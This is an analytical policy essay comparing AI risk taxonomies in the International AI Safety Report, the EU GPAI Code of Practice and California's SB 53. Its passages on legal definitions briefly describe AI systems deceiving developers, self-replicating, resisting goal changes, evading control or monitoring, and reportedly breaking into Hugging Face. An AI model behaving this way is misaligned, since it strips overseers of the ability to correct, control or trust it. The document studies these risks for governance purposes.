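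A defender of the laws could reply that regulators had little choice, because they can so far set thresholds only for dangers that someone can test for. If a law forbids releasing models above a certain level of capability, both the developer and the regulator need a way to measure that level. A company without access to classified information, for example, can't properly test a model's nuclear weapons capabilities.

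The reply is persuasive about thresholds but not about the list as a whole. Companies pay for much of the testing, so a danger they neglect could stay untested and therefore unregulated. Lawmakers can prevent this by listing a danger before a test for it exists. The EU code requires OpenAI to assess manipulation whether or not a good test exists, and the company now says it is in the early stages of developing an approach.

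Instead of a test score, regulators can also ask for a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear companies produce. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI calls for developers to write structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such an argument could cover dangers that have no agreed threshold. OpenAI concedes that making safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation is still an aspiration, and when it published the paper it had not finished the framework that would set out these practices.

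## The International AI Safety Report's classification of risks

Company frameworks tend to leave out risks that nobody knows how to test for. The International AI Safety Report can include them because no model's release depends on the report. Its February 2026 edition covers eight risks, only four of which match the standard list. Even so, an edited version of a phrase from the 2024 interim report later became part of California's SB 53.

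### Who commissions and writes the report

Bengio (2024) published the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, six months after governments commissioned the report at Bletchley. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shares the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. In the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) thanks the British government for agreeing that the scientists should have "complete independence".

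That independence also means governments haven't endorsed the contents. Each edition carries a disclaimer that the text doesn't represent the views of any government that supported it. The international panel gives only technical feedback.

The International AI Safety Report recommends no policies, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face, in which rules made too early may turn out to be useless or harmful, while waiting for firm evidence may leave a society unprepared. The report therefore includes a risk to identify it as needing study, not to call for a law about it.

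The number of contributing experts grew from 75 for the interim report to 96 in January 2025 and more than 100 in 2026. The United States nominated a Commerce Department official to the panel for the first two editions. The 2026 edition's list of countries includes China but not the United States, although most of the companies whose safety frameworks the report compares are American.

### Eight risks in three classes

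The report classifies risks by how the harm comes about. In malicious use, someone sets out to cause harm with AI. In a malfunction, nobody intends the harm, but the system fails or behaves in a way that causes it. Systemic risks come from many people and organisations using AI at once. Bengio and colleagues relied on evidence published before December 2025, so the last column below is a year old:

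| Class | Risk | What it covers | Evidence in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent | Many documented cases, but little systematic data |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | AI-generated content that changes people's beliefs | Effective in experiments; real-world use not yet widespread |
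| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Finding software flaws and writing malicious code | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI; unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical risks | Help with developing weapons | Models match experts on many tests; effect on real attacks uncertain |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges | Invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice | Documented harm, though many kinds of failure have become less likely |
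| Malfunctions | Loss of control | AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | Systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts | Automation of a wide range of cognitive work | No effect on overall employment; some signs of lower demand for early-career workers |
| Systemic risks | Risks to human autonomy | People becoming less able to make informed choices and act on them | Early signs that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking |

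The standard list instead sorts dangers mostly by subject, such as weapons or cyber. The two methods can put the same event in different categories. Suppose a chatbot convinces thousands of people that a vaccine is poisonous. The report would class this as malicious use if a propagandist set up the chatbot to do it, and as a reliability problem if the model made up the claim by itself. The case would also concern human autonomy if people believed the claim because they had stopped checking what AI told them.

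The EU code and the 2026 report differ in the same way on accidents. The code's CBRN entry includes them. The report changed "attacks" to "risks" in the title of its biological and chemical chapter but kept it under malicious use, where accidents don't really fit.

The report also separates loss of control from ordinary failures by AI agents. It treats agents as a reliability problem because they act with little supervision and people have fewer chances to step in. An agent that deletes a company's database has malfunctioned, but if staff can switch it off, they haven't lost control in the report's sense.

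### What changed between editions

The three classes have stayed the same since the interim report. The risks within them have changed more:

| Class | Interim report, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Same | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
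| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Same | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | Dropped |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Same | Same |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Same | Labour market impacts |
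| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI research and development divide | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | Same | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Environment | Same | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Privacy | Same | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Copyright | Same | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | No entry | No entry | Human autonomy |

The first full edition, published in January 2025, mostly renamed the interim report's categories. "Dual use science", which means research that can help or harm people, became the narrower "biological and chemical attacks". The interim report also had a section on "cross-cutting risk factors", the technical and social conditions that make several risks worse. The full edition no longer lists these among the risks, but it has a section on technical and societal challenges for managing risk.

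The International AI Safety Report dropped "disinformation" from the title of its manipulation entry in 2025 and "public opinion" in 2026. The 2026 title is therefore no longer limited to false content or to manipulation of the general public.

Two shorter updates appeared between the full editions because the field was moving too fast for an annual report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The *First key update* (October 2025) covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the *Second key update* (November 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has copies of both on its website.

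The biggest change came in February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues removed six risks and added one. They explain that they consulted widely and then narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They cite the Bletchley Declaration's distinction between frontier risks and broader concerns such as fairness and privacy. The first two editions had covered both groups, so the report is now closer in scope to the policy lists.

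The new scope doesn't fully explain which risks stayed. In January 2025, Bengio listed six harms as already well established: scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable outputs and privacy violations. The 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy but kept the other four. Scams might fit the new scope because better models make them more convincing and so create new dangers at the frontier. The same reasoning could apply to privacy, because better models can also infer more about a person from scattered data, which the January 2025 edition listed as a privacy risk.

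The writers also wanted to avoid repeating the work of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven areas, including the environment, human rights, child safety and the economy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The two reports still overlap, since the UN panel also covers autonomy and reliability. None of the UN report's seven headings mentions privacy or copyright.

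The January 2025 edition described environmental damage that was rising quickly, with no clear sign of slowing. The 2026 edition removed this risk, so a policymaker who reads only that edition could easily miss it. Its removal doesn't mean that the writers found it harmless.

### Where the standard list appears

The International AI Safety Report splits the four risks on the standard list between two categories. It puts cyberattacks, manipulation, and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, next to fraud, and loss of control under malfunctions, next to reliability. It lists none of the four under systemic risks, although the EU code classifies them all as systemic. The report doesn't rank its eight risks, so it gives no basis for treating these four as a higher tier.

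The report comes closest to the standard list in its chapter on risk management, where Bengio and colleagues describe company safety frameworks. Most of these focus on CBRN weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. Of the 12 frameworks compared, only those of Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, list manipulation as a risk. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks focus less on some prominent harms, including unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. They report the companies' choices without adopting them as their own.

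The report's weapons chapter covers biological and chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have done less to evaluate the chemical risks. The report has no section on nuclear or radiological weapons.

Even for biology, it is hard to estimate danger from test results. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But making a weapon also takes equipment, materials and practical skill.

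"Uplift studies" try to measure how much AI helps by comparing people who use an AI system with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date. A more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Researchers often use harmless stand-ins for the real task, such as growing a low-risk bacterium, to avoid breaking the law or spreading dangerous knowledge. The results therefore depend on how closely the stand-in resembles making a weapon.

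The chapter also covers specialised biological AI tools, such as those that design proteins. Only 3% of 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Most of those were fully open source, so anyone can download and run them, and the safeguards that companies put on their own chatbots don't apply to them.

This evidence gives good reason to worry about biological weapons and weaker reason to worry about chemical ones. The chapter does not clearly support an entry covering all four types of CBRN weapons.

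### From the report to California's law

SB 53 is the clearest case of a law borrowing from the international report, though it did so through an intermediate document. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked three academic and policy leaders for a report on how the state should govern AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They write that they "build directly upon" the international report, and they repeat its three classes and summarise the risks in each. Bommasani had also worked on the international report, and Bengio reviewed a draft of the Californian one.

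In July, Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53 to include the California report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a memo by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the final law as codifying parts of the report.

The statute's opening findings, which explain why the legislature acted, name the California report, and several repeat its main principles almost word for word, as the text on AGORA shows. The California report listed whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key ways to increase transparency, but the matching finding in SB 53 omits third-party evaluations.

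Another finding warns of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", which are two of the report's three classes. The examples that follow can be traced through all four documents:

| Document | Jobs | Attacks | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "large-scale labour market impacts" | "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks" | "society losing control over general-purpose AI" |
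| First edition, January 2025 | Same | Same | Same |
| California report, June 2025 | Same, in American spelling | Same | "loss of control" |
| SB 53, September 2025 | No entry | "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks" | "loss of control" |

The finding uses the word "hacking", while SB 53's operative definition of catastrophic risk refers to a "cyberattack", so the finding's wording probably came from elsewhere. Together with the shared order of the examples and the law's references to the California report, this difference is strong evidence of the borrowing.

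The legislature removed the category of systemic risks from the sentence, along with its only example, the risk to jobs. The California report had set a precedent by leaving AI's effect on work out of its scope, though it repeated the international report's concern about jobs.

SB 53 also leaves out the disagreement among experts. The international report and the California report both said that some experts thought these dangers were decades away. SB 53 doesn't mention this, though it retains some caution, stating only that "there is concern" that AI "could" have such capabilities.

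The California report also loosened the meaning of loss of control by leaving out the condition that there be no clear way to regain it. Bommasani and colleagues describe it as models operating "in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". Under that description, an unattended agent that deletes a database would qualify, even if someone could stop it a minute later.

The borrowed sentence mentions only biological attacks, so it can't explain why SB 53's operative definition covers nuclear and radiological weapons. The California report discusses CBRN weapons in a separate section that draws on documents from AI companies, including one in which OpenAI rated a model as medium risk for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy. The legislature may have taken the broader category from this section, but the term "CBRN" was already so common that its appearance in the law is only weak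 evidence of that.

The same problem arises with "marginal risk", the risk AI adds beyond what people can already do with older technology. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on this risk. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, which fits the recommendation. But Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2023, so the legislature could have taken the idea from several sources.

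### Similar lists in Europe and China

All four of the EU code's specified systemic risks also have a counterpart in the report, whose interim edition came out before drafting of the code began. But matching subjects are much weaker evidence of borrowing than matching sentences, and Shevlane and colleagues had covered largely the same risks in 2023, before either document existed.

If the code's drafters took their subjects from the report, they added nuclear and radiological weapons but didn't adopt the report's definitions of loss of control and systemic risk.

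China's governance frameworks also cover some of the same dangers as the report, and a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the report's panel for the first two editions. The researcher could have carried ideas from the panel to China or from China to the panel, but these facts don't show that either happened.

### The report describes the rules it influenced

The 2026 edition discusses the EU code, SB 53, China's Framework 2.0 and a new South Korean law. Bengio and colleagues judge it too early to know whether the new legal requirements make AI safer.

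For SB 53, this is circular, because the law contains wording from earlier editions of the report. As with the government texts of 2023, the law and the report are therefore not independent judgements.

The reports also draw on overlapping evidence. The January 2025 edition mentioned that one company had raised its biological risk rating from low to medium. The California report cited similar ratings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the 2026 edition cites further precautions by the same three companies. Much of this evidence therefore comes from tests that a few developers ran on their own models.

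## How the EU code of practice arrived at four specified risks

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) names the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report among the international documents the drafters used to judge whether a risk was widely recognised. The drafters' list of risks went from six in November 2024 to five in December, and to four when the code came out in July 2025.

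Appendix 1 of the code's safety chapter sets out the criteria for selecting the four specified risks. One of the code's vice-chairs maintains an online copy of the full text, *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025).

### The criteria in Appendix 1

The appendix begins with five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. These come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The appendix's examples include major accidents, damage to infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power, and "non-human welfare".

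The three essential characteristics of a systemic risk restate the rest of the Act's definition. Probably the most restrictive requirement is that the risk be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Older and cheaper models can write spam about as well as the newest ones, so even large amounts of spam do not meet this requirement.

Six more characteristics contribute to the judgement:

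- The risk grows with a model's capabilities, or may emerge at the frontier.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can happen faster than people can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The code doesn't weight these six characteristics or set a minimum number that a risk must have. Four of them fit sudden disasters better than slow, widespread harms. A handful of people could release an engineered virus that spreads faster than health services can respond. A biased model that thousands of employers use to screen job applicants might also harm many people, but reach is the only one of the six it clearly has.

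Signatories also consider where a risk could come from. The appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (things a model tends to do) and 13 other factors, such as how many people use the model and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. The capabilities include long-term planning, knowing when someone is testing the model, and automating AI research. Shevlane and colleagues had proposed testing for all three in 2023, but the first government lists mostly left them out.

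The appendix then names the four specified risks but doesn't show how the drafters assessed each candidate risk against the criteria. Outsiders can apply the criteria themselves, but they can't check the drafters' assessments.

### What the four definitions cover

The CBRN entry covers "attacks or accidents" that a model enables, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the harm they could achieve. A chatbot that coaches a novice through growing a virus lowers the barriers, while one that helps a trained virologist make the virus more contagious increases the potential harm. Under the code's glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is a minimum, so a signatory that tests only for help to novices would probably fall short.

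The second draft was narrower. It covered only attacks with weapons, and its one example was lowering the barriers to such attacks. It also had a note protecting legitimate scientific research, but the final entry omits that note.

For cyber offence, the attacks must be both "large-scale" and "sophisticated", which excludes a million crude phishing emails or a clever break-in to one laptop. As with CBRN, the entry covers both lower barriers and greater impact. Its examples include "operational use", a phrase from the G7 code and recital 110 that was missing from this entry in the second draft. The drafters may have gone back to the older texts for it.

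Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities is enough. The entry lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and "power-seeking behaviour". The glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so a developer doesn't have to show that a model meant to deceive anyone.

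The second draft had tied loss of control to threats to public safety or to other systemic risks. The final definition drops that condition and treats the loss itself as the danger. It also concerns control over a particular model, so the passive loss of control described in the international report, in which people gradually hand over too many decisions, fits the definition only if they also lose the ability to direct or stop the model.

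The harmful manipulation entry covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The second draft called this risk "large-scale, harmful manipulation" and gave election interference as an example. The final text drops "large-scale" and the election example, and adds "high-stakes decision-makers" as possible targets. A months-long effort to mislead a single finance minister could now count. The entry emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

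None of the definitions contains a number, so each signatory has to decide what "significantly", "large-scale" and "reliably" mean for its own models. When in doubt, signatories are to read the appendix in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm is and how the Act defines systemic risk.

### Why the code refers to "international approaches"

The appendix describes the four risks as "taking into account international approaches". The phrase comes from Article 56(1) of the AI Act, which governs how the AI Office supports the writing of codes. Recital 110, which takes most of its list from the G7 code, uses similar language. Article 56 also requires the code to identify the "type and nature" of systemic risks and, where appropriate, their sources, so the appendix deals with types, nature and sources in turn.

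The drafters only had to take into account what other bodies had done, so they had to consider it but could disagree with it.

The second draft was more specific about what this involved. One of its considerations, called "coverage", was whether major international frameworks sufficiently recognised a risk. It gave four examples:

- the G7's Hiroshima code
- the interim international report
- an interim report by a United Nations advisory body on AI
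- an OECD paper on future AI risks

The final appendix drops the coverage test and the four names and keeps only the general phrase.

A risk is more likely to pass a test of this kind if it is already on other lists. Some people also worked on several of these documents. Bengio chaired the code's working group on technical safeguards while leading the international report. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the July 2023 paper that gave four examples of frontier risks, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. Neither led the group on risk assessment, so their roles aren't evidence that they chose the list. But the code's agreement with the earlier documents isn't independent confirmation of them, because the code's drafters treated agreement as a reason to include a risk.

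### What changes when a risk is on the list

Measure 2.1 of the code makes the four specified risks compulsory. For other dangers, a signatory compiles a list of candidates from the five types, analyses their nature and sources, and makes its own judgement. The four specified risks go straight to the next stage.

For example, if a company concludes that its model's threat to privacy isn't systemic, the code's later steps don't apply to that risk. The company can't exclude cyber offence this way, because it is one of the four specified risks.

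Once a signatory has identified a risk, its duties are nearly the same whether or not the risk is on the list. The exception is that specified risks must have measurable tiers of capability. According to Zacherl's copy of the text, a signatory must estimate, for every risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The AI Office therefore receives each company's forecast for all four specified risks, but may receive none for a risk outside the list.

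Listing a risk also costs money, because signatories must evaluate their models for it. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The evaluation teams need expertise in the subject and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A signatory must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is no more dangerous than one it has already shown to be acceptably safe.

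The AI Office can still raise other risks. When signatories compile their own lists, they must take into account relevant information from the Office and from the scientific panel that advises on the Act. The Office could therefore press a company to consider, say, risks to children's mental health without amending the code. The company would still be the first to decide whether the risk was systemic.

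### From six risks to four

DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, a law firm's summary, gives the six risks in the November 2024 version. Two of them later lost their own entries:

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Listed, for weapons attacks | Listed, for attacks and accidents |
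| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Control | Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control |
| Manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation |
| Automated AI research | Listed | An example under loss of human oversight | A possible cause of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Large-scale discrimination | Large-scale, illegal discrimination | An example for signatories to consider |

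Automated AI research was the first risk to lose its own entry. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised the original concern: using models for this work could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable results. The second draft, dated 19 December 2024, kept that concern but moved it under loss of human oversight. In the final text, a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" appears only as one way that people might lose control.

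That leaves a gap if a company's models make its research ten times faster while staff can still stop them at any moment. Nobody has lost control, so the final definition doesn't clearly apply, although the company may soon have a far more dangerous model. Signatories could still identify the acceleration as a systemic risk, since the ability to automate AI research remains on the code's list of sources of systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both track it in their own frameworks, so their lists are more explicit than the EU's on this point.

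The drafters removed discrimination from the list later, between the second draft and the final text. In December 2024 they had already narrowed the entry to large-scale illegal discrimination that arose from a model's own tendencies, excluding deliberate misuse. One example was the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions.

The third draft came out in March 2025. It had 16 commitments for developers of the most advanced models and removed the numerical performance indicators that earlier drafts proposed, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

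The final code still refers to discrimination in several places. It lists "non-discrimination" among the examples that signatories draw on, and "discriminatory bias" among the propensities that could give rise to a systemic risk. Signatories also have 15 days to report a serious incident in which their model led to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. But a company can now decide that discrimination by its model isn't a systemic risk, which the second draft would not have allowed.

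In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of risks might belong in the office's own guidelines instead of the code. It reasoned that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every developer, including those that don't sign the code. The list stayed in the code, so developers that don't sign have no fixed set of risks to assess.

### Was it right to shorten the list?

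The objection to dropping discrimination starts from the Act itself, which includes fundamental rights alongside public health and safety in its definition of systemic risk and lists harmful bias and discrimination in recital 110. It is fair to ask why a voluntary code should give less weight to a danger that the legislature named. The code also leaves the decision to developers, who would have to pay for the extra testing.

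The practical criteria in the second draft don't explain the removal of discrimination either. They favoured risks that international frameworks recognised, that a developer could assess, and that someone had already shown how to test for. Discrimination did well on all three. The G7 code and the interim international report both covered bias, and tests for it existed before most tests for loss of control.

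Companies have reasons to want a short list. Each extra risk on the list means more tiers, forecasts and outside evaluations, and the few people qualified to do this work would have to cover more subjects. A developer also can't see every use of its model. An employer that screens applicants with a general-purpose model knows which candidates it rejected, but the model's developer usually doesn't. On this view, rules for the employer and its software supplier would address discrimination better.

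The AI Act does have such rules for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, but the EU has postponed them. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. From the same date, some users of these systems must assess their effects on fundamental rights. Until then, the argument that other rules cover the problem is weaker than it was when the drafters finished the code.

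The drafters' reasons are only partly public. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs and vice-chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without connecting either to discrimination. They stress that the core of the Act's definition is a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, and they urge the Commission to say clearly that the obligations apply only to such risks.

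The best available explanation for the removal of discrimination is that the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to advanced capabilities. Software far simpler than a frontier model can discriminate against job applicants, so discrimination is hard to fit within that requirement. A critic could answer that employers will trust only highly capable models with important decisions, and that a single biased model could then affect thousands of workplaces at once. That reach is relevant, but the Act requires specificity as well, so the drafters' reading fits its wording better. This doesn't show that discrimination is a smaller harm, and the code would be easier to defend if the drafters had published their reasons for removing each risk.

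### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, with no explanation for the lower number. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms. The four risks may have no practical effect on them, because the safety chapter is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models.

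Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It has therefore accepted the four specified risks, but must show in some other way that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta declined to sign the code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the Commission's list of signatories either. Developers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance "through other means" (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Meta must therefore still assess any systemic risks from its most advanced models, but it has not promised to include the code's four specified risks. The AI Office could still compare a company's assessment with the code's list and ask why the company had left out a risk.

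Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test their models, order changes and restrict a model's access to the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission also opened a complaints tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The code's chairs had asked for a dedicated channel a year earlier.

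They had also asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

The first test came in July, before the powers took effect, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, Gao reported. Benifei called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

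On 24 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce it. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. In the new requests, the Office assumed that companies had already prepared their documents and had either signed the code or found another way to comply.

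Criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement continued into October (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Late that month, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret part of the code. It covers who inside a company should be responsible for managing systemic risks.

By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

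In an open letter that Uuk summarised, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including the results of the companies' own evaluations.

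## Catastrophic risk as defined by California, New York and Illinois

Unlike the EU code, California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds for harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York and Illinois have since copied its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

### SB 53's definition, clause by clause

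A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material". The copy of the statute on AGORA defines neither word and sets no probability threshold, so the developer is the first to judge whether a risk qualifies. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic might be material because so many people could die, or a court might find it too remote.

The developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the harm, but they needn't be its main cause. A model could meet this test by supplying the one step a terrorist couldn't manage alone. The activities include developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so a model that the company never releases can still pose a catastrophic risk, for instance if thieves copy it from the company's servers.

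Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its September analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortens this to "more than 50 deaths", which makes the threshold sound higher than it is. Damage to intangible property counts, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't.

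All of the harm must come from a single incident, a term the statute does not define. If a model defrauded 30,000 people over six months, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or thousands.

Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
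- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 covers only part of offensive cyber capability, because its condition about human oversight applies to cyberattacks as well as to the four crimes. If a criminal gang uses a model to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, then directs the attack, that attack falls outside the cyber clause even if it shuts down hospitals and kills 200 people. An attack by an agent that the gang launched and left alone probably falls inside it.

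Evading control counts only if it could lead to harm above the threshold. If a model copies itself to outside servers and then sits idle, the escape alone doesn't meet the legal definition of a catastrophe. But this clause is broader than the other two in that it doesn't restrict how the harm comes about, so any route to 51 casualties is enough once a model has evaded control.

### What the definition excludes

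The most important exclusion covers information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. According to the committee's analysis, a search engine may point someone to facts about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can combine them into a guide to making one. On that reasoning, a developer couldn't rely on the exclusion just because the separate facts were online. It also couldn't rely on a competitor's chatbot giving the same answer, since that chatbot runs on a foundation model too.

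SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use of a model. Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This second exclusion seems to add little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

### What developers have to do about a catastrophic risk

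SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and doesn't forbid a developer from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A large developer (more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it secures unreleased models. The company sets its own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, so it decides how to turn "more than 50 people" into something it can test.

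The framework can still restrict a release indirectly. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain threshold, releasing one violates the law because it breaks that promise.

Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on fines covers only large developers, so it sets no penalty for smaller ones that break these rules. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines.

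Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to, tampering with, or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. If thieves stole the weights of a company's best model, this law would not require the company to report the theft unless someone got hurt.

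The legislature repeated the definition in the state's Labor Code to protect whistleblowers, where it covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including the smaller ones. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that the definition's high threshold and the restriction to staff in critical safety roles leave most employees unprotected. The article is right about the restriction but overstates the effect of the threshold, because safety staff can also report any violation of the transparency rules. For example, an engineer in one of those roles can report that the company skipped a test promised in its framework without having to show that 50 people might die.

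### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

The definition descends from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early version of the bill used the term "hazardous capability", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The term meant a model's ability to make certain harms much easier to cause, including mass casualties from CBRN weapons, and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting criminally on its own.

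The later text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), replaced this with "critical harm". It kept these three subjects, along with an open-ended entry for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. It also set much stricter requirements, under which developers had to be able to shut a model down completely and couldn't release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

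SB 53 was at first a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The version in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) used the term "critical risk" and set the bar at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion. By July the term was "catastrophic risk", and the harm had to involve a "dangerous capability" from a separate list, as the committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows. In September the legislature merged that list into the definition of catastrophic risk. The table compares these texts with the later laws in New York and Illinois:

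| Text | Term | Harm threshold | Can separate events count together? | Cyberattacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
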